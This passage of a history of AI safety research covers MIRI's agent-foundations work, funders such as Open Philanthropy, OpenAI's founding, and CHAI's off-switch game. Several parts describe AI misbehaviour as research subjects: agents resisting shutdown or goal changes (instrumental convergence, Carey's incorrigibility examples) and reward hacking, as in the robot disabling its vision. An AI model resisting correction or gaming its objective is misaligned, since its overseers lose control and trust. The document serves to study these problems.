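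Karnofsky's influence on the decision is hard to judge. Muehlhauser's reforms had begun before the critique, and the announcement does not mention it. But in a later reply, Karnofsky had said that an organization with a narrow mission, such as working out how to design provably safe goals, would be easier to hold to account than one with the broad aim of reducing risk from AI. In 2013 MIRI became much more like that narrower organization.

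### The workshops

MIRI, then still under its old name, held the first of its new research workshops from November 11 to 18, 2012. According to MIRI, the four participants were Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, both of Google. The workshop went well enough that MIRI held five more in 2013. The attendance figures and results in the table come from MIRI's *2013 in Review*.

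| Workshop | Participants | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 4 | Logic, probability and self-reference | A new probabilistic logic |
| April 2013 (three weeks) | 12, of whom 5 stayed throughout | As many open problems as possible | Progress on three, including the Löbian obstacle |
| July 2013 | 8 | Uncertainty about mathematics; agents that reason about themselves | Less progress per day than in April |
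| September 2013 | 11 | Decision theory | New test problems and some partial formalizations |
| November 2013 (Oxford) | 11 | Same as July | Ideas developed further in December |
| December 2013 | 13 | Same as July | Seven technical reports |

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, because one could then write a sentence that declares itself false. Christiano and the others worked around this limit with their probabilistic logic, which lets a system assign probabilities to its sentences, including sentences about those probabilities. The system can give a sentence such as "my probability is below one half" a probability of one half without contradiction, as long as it remains uncertain about the exact value of its own probabilities. It can still estimate each probability to within any margin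 of error, however small.

MIRI expected most later workshops to cost only about $5,000 each, which weakens Muehlhauser's claim that serious research had to wait for millions of dollars a year. A permanent team did need that much, but four people had produced a result in a week, and the institute could probably have tried something similar years earlier. It had already held one decision theory workshop in 2010, which led to a mailing list where people outside the institute did much of the later work.

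Muehlhauser judged that MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in the previous 12 years combined, though it had published little in those years. At the end of 2013, Yudkowsky was the only researcher among MIRI's five full-time staff. Thirty-five researchers had attended that year's workshops, but only three were assistant professors or above, and Muehlhauser was disappointed by how little independent work followed. The leading researchers he approached often complained that MIRI's problems were not formal enough or took too much effort to understand.

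The workshops were most successful at recruitment. MIRI had put a list of recommended mathematics courses on its website, and Nate Soares, a software engineer, worked through several of the textbooks quickly enough to attend a workshop that year. MIRI hired him in 2014, along with another participant, Benja Fallenstein. Soares replaced Muehlhauser as executive director in 2015.

### The Löbian obstacle

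Yudkowsky's seed AI would have had to keep good goals each time it rewrote itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff turned part of this requirement into the mathematical problem of how an agent could justify building a successor that reasons the same way it does. They called an agent "tiling" if it could approve an unlimited series of similar successors, like identical tiles covering a floor.

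The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. For any sentence φ, let □φ mean "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

**If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.**

The sentence □φ → φ means "if T proves φ, then φ is true." Anyone who trusts T would accept it for every φ. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove it only when T can prove φ. If T could prove it for the false sentence 0 = 1, then T would also prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

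The proof resembles the old puzzle about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Assume that T proves □φ → φ.

1. Write a sentence ψ that means "if T proves ψ, then φ." In symbols, ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ. Logicians have a standard method for constructing such self-referring sentences.
2. Suppose that T proves ψ. Then T proves □ψ → φ. T can also verify its own proof of ψ, so it proves □ψ. Putting the two together, T proves φ. T can follow this reasoning itself, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
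3. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. Combining this with step 2, T proves □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T has now proved ψ, and therefore also proves □ψ.
5. From □ψ and □ψ → φ, T proves φ.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in T, that the action will achieve its goal G. It is deciding whether to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The agent cannot foresee everything the successor will do, just as the programmers of a strong chess program cannot foresee its moves. The agent therefore needs a general proof that whatever the successor does will achieve G.

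1. From the successor's program, the agent can prove that if the successor takes an action b, then T proves that b achieves G.
2. The agent needs a stronger conclusion, that if the successor takes b, then b really does achieve G.
3. To get there, it has to prove in T that "if T proves that b achieves G, then b achieves G." This is □φ → φ, where φ is the sentence "b achieves G."
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if T already proves that b achieves G.
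5. The agent would therefore have to check every action in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can work things out for itself.

An agent can justify a successor that uses a weaker system. If T consists of a system S plus the assumption that everything S proves is true, an agent using T can justify a successor using S. But that successor can only justify one that uses an even weaker system. An agent that starts with ten such assumptions runs out after ten generations, even though a self-improving AI is supposed to get better at reasoning over time.

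Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described partial ways around this problem. One, the "infinite waterfall", uses an endless descending series of systems, each of which can establish that the next is trustworthy. Another, Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism", has each agent reason with a trust level of unspecified size, which falls by one with each successor. Both methods had technical drawbacks, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left the problem open.

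The obstacle applies to agents that require proof, and no practical AI works that way. People learn to trust their colleagues, and engineers new software, from experience and uncertain judgment. Yudkowsky did not think that proof alone would make an AI safe. He had told Karnofsky that an AI with provably stable self-modification might work, whereas one built without any such proofs was certain to fail. The first claim is modest, but the paper does not support the second. It does show that one obvious way for an agent to trust a copy of itself fails for a precise reason, which nobody would have found by describing the problem in words.

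The same theorem can help agents cooperate. Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues studied the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. Their players were programs that could read each other's source code. One program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other rather than waiting for each other forever. This is because it can be proved that if a proof of their cooperation exists, they will cooperate, and Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof does exist.

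### The 2014 agenda

In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI said it planned to leave most outreach and strategic research to university groups and spend more on its technical agenda. Soares and Fallenstein published that agenda in December as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI later replaced the first part of the title with "Agent Foundations", which became the usual name for this kind of research.

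The agenda had three parts. The largest was about designing agents that reliably pursue whatever goals they have. It covered four subjects:

- **World-models.** AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had described in equations, models the world as something separate from itself. It has no way to represent the fact that the world contains the computer it runs on, so it might destroy that computer without expecting any harm to itself.
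- **Decision theory.** An agent needs a rule for what would happen if it acted differently, which is difficult to define when the agent is a program whose output is already determined, or when others can predict it.
- **Logical uncertainty.** An agent needs reasonable beliefs about mathematical facts that it has not had time to work out.
- **Vingean reflection.** An agent needs a way to reason about successors smarter than itself. Tiling agents belong here.

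The second part was about corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off even when its goals give it a reason to resist. Soares, Fallenstein and two colleagues tried to define goals that would make an agent indifferent to being switched off, but none of the definitions they examined produced all the behavior they wanted.

The third part was about value specification, or how to give an agent the right goals. It was the part closest to Yudkowsky's work on coherent extrapolated volition, and the least mathematically precise.

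### Logical induction

MIRI's most important result came from its work on logical uncertainty. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues presented a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Standard probability theory has difficulty with this because it requires every provable statement to have a probability of 1, even if nobody has found the proof. But someone who has not calculated a distant digit of π should assign a probability of about one in ten that it is a 7.

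"Logical Induction" describes a market in which every mathematical sentence has a share that will be worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the probability that the reasoner assigns to the sentence that day, so a price of 30 cents means 30%. A theorem prover slowly publishes proofs, and traders try to profit from any pattern the prices don't yet reflect. A trader can be any strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably fast, as long as a small change in prices only slightly changes what it buys and sells.

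If a share in some sentence and a share in its negation always cost 40 cents each, a trader could buy one of each every day for 80 cents. Exactly one of the two would turn out to be worth a dollar, so the trader would gain 20 cents a day without risk. To prevent this, the two prices have to approach a total of one dollar. Other traders look for subtler mistakes, such as a price that stays low for statements the prover always ends up proving.

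A market meets the "logical induction criterion" if no such trader can exploit it. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. On each day, these gains and losses are calculated over every combination of true and false sentences that the published proofs have not yet ruled out.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this criterion. Each day their program adds traders to a list, limits how much each trader on the list can lose, and combines them all into one large trader. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist because traders must respond smoothly to prices.

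The criterion also implies that the prices settle down over time and, in the limit, obey the laws of probability. The reasoner learns to predict many patterns of theorems long before the prover reaches them. If a series of digits has no pattern that fast traders can detect, the reasoner gives each possible digit a probability of about one in ten. Although T cannot prove its own consistency, the reasoner becomes confident that no proof in T up to a given length will produce a contradiction, even when that length grows very quickly.

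Self-reference also causes less trouble here. For example, a sentence might mean "my price today is below 50 cents." Traders would buy it if the price were clearly lower, because it would be true, and sell it if the price were clearly higher, because it would be false. So the price of such sentences approaches 50 cents.

The program was unusable in practice because it searches for prices by brute force, and the computation required grows extremely fast. The guarantees also apply only in the long run, so a reasoner that meets the criterion could hold wildly wrong beliefs for the first billion days. "Logical Induction" showed that good reasoning under logical uncertainty is possible and gave a precise account of what it involves, but it did not show how to do it with a reasonable amount of computation. It also did not produce an agent that could safely approve its successors, since beliefs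 alone do not determine what an agent should do.

### The case for starting with theory

In a 2015 essay, *MIRI's Approach*, Soares used the history of computer chess to defend this way of working. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing machine had to contain a hidden person, because no mechanism could deal with the uncertain choices in a game. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer with unlimited speed could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation of the game. Such a computer was impossible to build, but Shannon's account showed what a practical program had to approximate. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

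Soares thought alignment research had not yet reached Shannon's stage, because even with unlimited computing power, nobody knew how to write a program that would reliably pursue a goal in the real world. Faster computers and better engineering would therefore not be enough. In 2016, MIRI's researchers said that most AI researchers ask how to build a practical system for some purpose, while they themselves asked how to achieve that purpose if some powerful capability were already available.

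The argument is a good reason for some people to do this work, but a less convincing reason to believe that practical progress has to wait. Shannon also described how a real machine could play reasonable chess by looking only a few moves ahead, so theory and engineering developed together. Chess has exact rules and an agreed definition of winning. An idealized agent may leave out the features that make actual AI systems dangerous.

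That worry grew during these years. In the autumn of 2012, shortly before MIRI's first workshop, a neural network called AlexNet won a leading image-recognition contest by a large margin, and researchers quickly adopted similar methods. The best AI systems were becoming programs that nobody had designed in detail, and mathematical results about an agent with a known goal and a known proof system were difficult to apply to them. MIRI responded in part in 2016, when Jessica Taylor and colleagues published a second agenda that started from machine learning systems, but its work on agent foundations continued.

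### Open Philanthropy's review

Karnofsky had stayed in contact with MIRI. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, he asked MIRI's leaders what each person was doing, and Yudkowsky answered that he needed to describe open problems as fast as possible. By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell and was considering a grant to MIRI. Open Philanthropy asked technical advisors and outside academics to assess a selection of MIRI's recent papers, and later published anonymized reviews of three of them.

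Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on its agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It was less sure of the second conclusion because some advisors thought the work could be valuable if done well. It compared the work it had reviewed to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

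Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $500,000 for general support in September 2016. It explained that its assessment could be wrong, that it wanted a wider range of alignment research, and that MIRI deserved credit for explaining the problem before most people took it seriously. It chose the amount to show that it saw real value in MIRI but did not endorse the institute strongly enough to meet all its needs. MIRI could have used more, since *MIRI update and fundraising case* reported that autumn that donors were giving less than usual.

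MIRI disagreed with the assessment of its research. Its best response was *Logical Induction*, which it released within days of the grant announcement and which the reviewers had not formally evaluated. Some of the papers they did read were earlier attempts at the same problem, and naturally looked less impressive than the solution. The new result made their verdict on MIRI's progress out of date almost at once, but it did not resolve their doubts about the agenda's relevance, because a better theorem about an idealized reasoner might still not help with real AI systems.

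Open Philanthropy partly changed its mind. In 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Its reasons included a very positive review of *Logical Induction* by a machine learning researcher it considered outstanding. By July 2022 it had given MIRI more than $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

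## New institutes and new funders around 2015

In 2012, donors who wanted to fund research on making advanced AI safe could choose between MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and only MIRI worked mainly on AI. By 2018, MIRI was one of several such organizations and had far less money than the richest of them. *Timeline of AI safety* dates the Foundational Research Institute to 2013, AI Impacts and the Future of Life Institute to 2014, OpenAI to 2015, the Center for Human-Compatible AI to 2016 and Ought to 2018. A popular book and rapid progress in neural networks had made the subject more respectable, and two new donors, Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, funded much of what followed.

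### "Superintelligence" and the Puerto Rico conference

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) collected about a decade of argument, much of it already familiar to readers of LessWrong. One of its claims, the "orthogonality thesis", is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Another, "instrumental convergence", is that almost any goal, not just the paperclip-making in his example, gives an AI reasons to keep running, gather resources and stop people from changing the goal.

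Bill Gates and Musk praised the book, and Burden and colleagues think the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed. They also question its assumption that a superintelligence would consistently maximize some quantity, since humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave that way.

The Future of Life Institute was a volunteer group whose founders included Jaan Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark. From January 2 to 5, 2015, it held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, partly funded by Tallinn. The organizing committee included the three founders of DeepMind, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, and his textbook co-author, Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The organizers barred journalists and prohibited repeating a speaker's remarks without permission. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference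 in Puerto Rico* (2015), one session considered whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction. Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk spoke, and Eliezer Yudkowsky sat on the panel with DeepMind's Shane Legg. Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's first research director that December, also attended.

An open letter followed that called for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial." More than 8,000 people eventually signed it, including research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Musk said the support of leading AI researchers had persuaded him to give $10 million for such research. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge announced the gift on January 15 and said most of it would go to technical work (CSER 2015).

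### The 2015 grants

Nearly 300 teams applied to the Future of Life Institute for the first share of Musk's money. On July 1 it chose 37 projects and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years, as Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. The institute later listed the total as $6.5 million. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), the largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a new Oxford and Cambridge center for AI policy. The smallest was $20,000.

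The organizers had expected to spend roughly half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest on law, ethics, economics and education. In three projects, researchers tried to infer people's preferences from their behavior. Tom Dietterich, president of the main American association of AI researchers, studied how a learning system could detect situations its designers had not anticipated. Other teams worked on autonomous weapons, the economic effects of AI and programs that explain their decisions.

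MIRI received a grant for its mathematics, and the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* describes one project that built on that approach and another that rejected it. The first team planned to write software for agents that use the partial solutions to the Löbian obstacle, so that researchers could study them as working programs. The Swiss laboratory IDSIA proposed a self-improving system that would not rely on proof. It would make small, reversible changes to itself, test them against experience, and keep only those that worked. This avoids Löb's theorem but gives up the guarantee that MIRI wanted, since a change can pass every early test and still cause harm later.

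Open Philanthropy, which had funded part of the round, reviewed it after 18 months. Grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organized or taken part in 87 workshops. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the round and had since joined Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. The reviewers had also become more worried that some academics would relabel their existing work as safety research without changing it, which can't be detected by counting papers and workshops.

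### Open Philanthropy enters the field

Open Philanthropy named risks from AI a priority in March 2015. That spring its staff and Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisors, read the first applications to the Future of Life Institute and concluded that $6 million would leave good projects unfunded. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. It had little confidence about which kinds of research would matter, so it wanted to support many of them and to make the subject attractive to mainstream academics.

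In 2016 Holden Karnofsky made AI a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He had previously given significant weight to the argument that future AI would be too different from current systems for early technical work to be useful. He now gave it less, partly because it is weaker if AI arrives soon and partly because researchers had shown him problems they could already work on. He also thought few people at safety organizations had substantial experience in machine learning.

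His early grants were consistent with that diagnosis. Most of the money went to places that already employed AI researchers.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 | More projects in the 2015 round |
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| September 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | General support |
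| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | General support, with a board seat for Karnofsky |
| July 2017 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $403,890 | Staff to assist the Berkeley center |
| Late 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | General support |
| 2018 | Ought | $525,000 | General support |

### OpenAI as a nonprofit

OpenAI opened on December 11, 2015, as a nonprofit research company with Musk and the investor Sam Altman as co-chairs. Sutskever directed its research, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was its chief technology officer. OpenAI (2015) said it aimed to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to make money, and would encourage its researchers to publish. *OpenAI Announced*, the press release that Brockman and Sutskever (2015) signed, said AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely," but the version now on OpenAI's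 website omits "safely."

OpenAI's founders announced commitments of $1 billion but received far less. According to OpenAI (2024), Brockman and Altman first planned to raise $100 million, and Musk urged them to announce the larger figure. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million was a large part of OpenAI's charitable income. Open Philanthropy (2017) mainly wanted influence over OpenAI. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other member, oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy argued that if transformative AI came early, a company building it would matter far more than any group working only on risk. It also disclosed that Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister.

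Hoffman calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI exceeded all its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI had mainly gained a safety funder's endorsement. The criticism has some force, because a board seat is useful only to the extent that the board controls the work. In 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing, so it created a company that could offer investors a limited return. The nonprofit kept formal control, but its annual expenses fell from $51 million to $3.3 million, according to tax filings described by WTOP, a Washington broadcaster.

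Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had broken its commitment to remain a nonprofit. A jury unanimously rejected his case in May 2026 (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). By then the nonprofit was called the OpenAI Foundation and the business was a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders. Even in 2017, when it was still purely a nonprofit, OpenAI worked mainly on making AI more capable.

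### Two small institutes

Katja Grace and Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014 to study when human-level AI might arrive and what would happen then. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, announced $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute, enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016. The project compared the computing power of brains and supercomputers, and searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. In 2016 Grace and several colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave much later dates when asked in the same survey about the automation of all jobs, so the answers were sensitive to wording.

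Brian Tomasik, a writer on animal suffering, and several Swiss effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers) started the Foundational Research Institute in 2013. The institute, which became the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020, studied how to prevent suffering on an enormous scale. It operated within the Effective Altruism Foundation, which relied on private donors. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay from the institute, argues that a smarter-than-human AI would plausibly be better than people at preserving itself and its goals, so anyone who influenced those goals early might affect the very long-term future. The institute studied conflict between AI systems as well as the goals of a single system, because threats and wars could cause great suffering even if each system did what its makers intended.

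### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016 with a five-year, $5,555,550 grant from Open Philanthropy. His colleagues included the roboticists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths. Russell already had several research grants, but Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* says he would not have announced a center without substantial new money. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate organization, hired contractors and part-time staff for the center. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave the center another five-year grant, of $11,955,246 according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

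Russell thought AI researchers had made a basic mistake by building machines to pursue fixed objectives. He proposed building machines that try to satisfy people's preferences but start out unsure what those preferences are. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell expressed this idea mathematically in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act in ways that maximize a numerical reward. Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from someone's behavior to the rewards that would explain it. But a robot that watches a person make coffee should conclude that the person wants coffee, not that the robot itself does.

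Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning therefore treats the person and the robot as two players in one game. On each turn both act, and both receive the same reward:

**R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)**

Here *s* is the state of the world, *a_H* is the person's action, *a_R* is the robot's, and θ is what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over θ's possible values, which it updates as it watches. Both players try to maximize their total reward over time.

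The best way to teach a robot is often different from the best way to do the task alone. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. A person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51, so the person slightly prefers paperclips. If they ignored the robot, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a general preference for paperclips and make 90 more, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 at first. But a robot that understands the person is teaching can infer that the two items are worth nearly the same and make 50 of each, for a total of 51.

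### The off-switch game

The same four researchers applied this idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game*, first released in 2016. Burden and colleagues explain that MIRI's attempts had failed because an agent that values shutdown too little will resist it, and one that values it too much will try to make people press the button. An exactly indifferent agent may take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they go badly. The Berkeley researchers wanted the robot to value the off switch because a person's use of it gives the robot information.

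Let U be the value to the person of some action the robot is considering. The robot does not know U. It has three choices:

- It can act at once, with an expected value of E[U], the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. A person who knows U and chooses correctly will allow the action if U is positive and switch the robot off if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)].

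max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so waiting is never worse than the other choices. It is strictly better if the robot assigns nonzero probability to both positive and negative values of U.

Suppose a gardening robot is deciding whether to cut down a tree that shades the vegetables. Cutting it down is worth +60 if the owner cares only about vegetables and −40 if the owner loves the tree. With a 50% chance of each, acting at once is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10. If the robot waits, the owner will let it cut down the tree in the first case and stop it in the second, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30. The robot therefore gains 20 by leaving the owner in control of the switch.

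The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and it can disappear if the owner makes mistakes. In the last column below, the owner presses the wrong button one time in ten.

| Robot's confidence that the owner wants the tree gone | Act at once | Wait for a perfect owner | Wait for an owner who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| 95% | 55 | 57 | 51.1 |
| 100% | 60 | 60 | 54 |

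At 50% confidence, the robot should wait unless the owner is wrong more than 40% of the time. At 95% confidence, the limit is about 3.4%. A completely certain robot gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect owner, and prefers to act if there is any chance the owner will make a mistake.

This is a problem because a robot that learns becomes more certain. Yudkowsky argued on the website Arbital that an AI that had learned everything it could from people would have no further reason to defer to them. That would be harmless if it had learned the right values. But if its designers had left the owner's love of the tree out of the possibilities it considered, it might become certain of +60 when the truth was −40. It would then interpret the owner's rush to the off switch as an error. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey gave small examples in which programmers' mistakes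 removed a robot's reason to obey a shutdown command in much this way.

Carey's objection seriously limits the result as a safety guarantee, because the theorem assumes that the robot's model of the person is sound, and people most need an off switch when something in the machine's design has gone wrong. The result is still useful to designers, since a robot with a fixed objective has no reason to wait. Carey suggested working toward a system whose obedience depends on one small, carefully checked component rather than on the accuracy of all its beliefs about human values.

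### Ought and factored cognition

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a cognitive scientist, launched Ought in San Francisco in 2018. The nonprofit studied how people could supervise an AI whose work is too difficult for them to check, a problem that Russell's center largely set aside. Researchers now call this problem scalable oversight. Christiano had suggested breaking a hard question into parts small enough for a person to judge, then training an AI to do what a large group of people working this way would do. The plan depends on whether difficult thinking can be divided this way, an approach Ought called "factored cognition."

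It works like an organization in which nobody has time to read the whole file. Each person has perhaps 15 minutes to answer a question or write smaller questions for other people, who see only what they need. Those people can divide their questions again, and the answers go back to whoever asked. If there are four levels below the first person and everyone above the bottom level asks three questions, the group has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 people and does about 30 hours of work.

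The method could fail even if everyone is careful. Some problems may require months of study before a person can ask a useful question. A person who sees only one part of a problem may also miss a mistake that is obvious from the whole. Ought could test for these failures with people before any AI was capable enough to need such supervision.

Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes an experiment with film reviews. Ought's staff wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about a review, supported by quotations. Each participant saw a single step, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether it was valid. If the group rejected a step, the whole argument failed. This exposed some of the false claims, because their arguments contained at least one implausible step. But participants often disagreed about the same step, so the method was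 unreliable even for arguments with only a few steps.

The experiment is modest evidence that people can check an argument in pieces, but not that they can solve hard problems that way, since anyone could have checked these claims by reading the review. Longer arguments would have been a better but harder test. If the group judges each step correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will judge all ten steps of an argument correctly only about 35% of the time.

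Human trials were also slow, because every additional level multiplied the number of people needed. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many small reading and writing tasks without special training. Ought could now give the steps to a model, and it began building Elicit, an AI research assistant. Elicit started as a forecasting tool and later helped people find and summarize scientific papers. In 2022 Stuhlmüller and his colleague Jungwon Byun argued that developers should supervise the steps by which an AI reaches an answer, because judging only the result rewards anything that looks successful. Elicit was meant to show that such a system could be useful. In 2023 it became a separate company that mainly sold research software, so it no longer fits this report's definition of an alignment organization.

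### How theoretical were they?

"Theory-focused" describes these organizations only loosely. It fits Russell's center best, since the center's best-known early results are theorems about idealized people and robots, although its members also worked with real robots. The Foundational Research Institute's theoretical work was philosophical. AI Impacts gathered historical data and survey answers, Ought ran experiments on people, and OpenAI trained neural networks from the beginning. The four independent organizations were alike in that none did its main early work on the most capable AI systems of the time.

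Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, was underrepresented among the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants. The small size of the grants was part of the reason. The institute had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, possibly because the application was too much work for so little money. Many of the three-year projects received an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost.

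## Researchers move into company safety teams, 2016–2020

Few people founded independent organizations for technical safety research between 2017 and 2020, although donors had more money for it than before. *Timeline of AI safety* lists three new research groups for 2018: Ought, the small Median Group and a center at Stanford University. Most of the other new organizations it lists for these years made grants, supported researchers or studied policy. The best funded, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, opened in Washington in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, almost twice what OpenAI had received from the same donor. Since money was available, a more likely reason for the lack of new research organizations is that many people who could have started one had taken jobs at OpenAI, DeepMind or Google Brain, then Google's other main AI laboratory.

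### Who moved

Paul Christiano attended MIRI's first research workshop in 2012 and helped start AI Impacts in 2014. After finishing a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, he went to OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him. Dario Amodei, who had advised Open Philanthropy on its early AI grants, moved from Google Brain to OpenAI around mid-2016 and became vice president of research. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017, built a team that worked on language models, and later left for DeepMind.

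Jan Leike began in theoretical research, writing his doctorate under Marcus Hutter, who had devised the idealized agent AIXI, and then spent six months at the Future of Humanity Institute, according to MDWiki's *Jan Leike*. He worked at DeepMind for four years before moving to OpenAI in early 2021, as Filan (2023) notes in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also became a safety researcher at DeepMind. Christiano, Leike and Krakovna had all worked with independent groups or university centers first, so the companies were partly hiring people whom the older institutes had drawn into the subject.

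The companies also wanted people with no such background. In a career-advice interview, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, Leike said DeepMind's safety team wanted more people with a doctorate in machine learning or equivalent experience. He advised students to publish a paper before applying for a doctorate and to meet future colleagues at the leading conferences. This path prepared people for jobs in company laboratories, and few who completed it would have had a reason to start a charity instead.

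### Why they went

In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in spring 2021, Christiano gave two reasons for wanting strong safety teams that work on the most advanced models. First, alignment might not be extremely hard, in which case the main danger would be developers doing a poor job under pressure, and a team that had already practiced on the best models would do better. Second, even if alignment required big new ideas, somebody would still have to test those ideas on real systems and put them to use. He had spent a long time at OpenAI largely to get such a team started.

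Computing power mattered less at first. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and four colleagues trained programs to play Atari video games from human judgments. They estimated that one training run cost about $25 in computing and, at the US minimum wage, $36 in labor. MIRI or the Berkeley center could have paid for many such runs, but the companies had engineers who could make deep reinforcement learning work and colleagues who had invented the methods. For the games, the team used a learning algorithm from DeepMind and software from OpenAI. By 2020 the safety researchers at OpenAI were studying large language models, for which computing power mattered much more.

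Companies also paid more than charities, but it is hard to tell how many of these moves were due to pay. The reasons Christiano gave were about the work.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016) set out a research program that suited company safety teams. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain and one at OpenAI, while Christiano was still at Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford. The paper dealt with "accidents", meaning harm that a machine learning system causes because its designers chose the wrong objective, trained it carelessly or made some other technical mistake. It aimed for problems that researchers could already test by experiment, and illustrated five of them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

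| Problem | What the robot might do | Source of the trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because this lets it clean faster | The objective covers cleaning and ignores everything else |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no messes | The objective has a loophole |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone along with the candy wrappers | People cannot check every decision |
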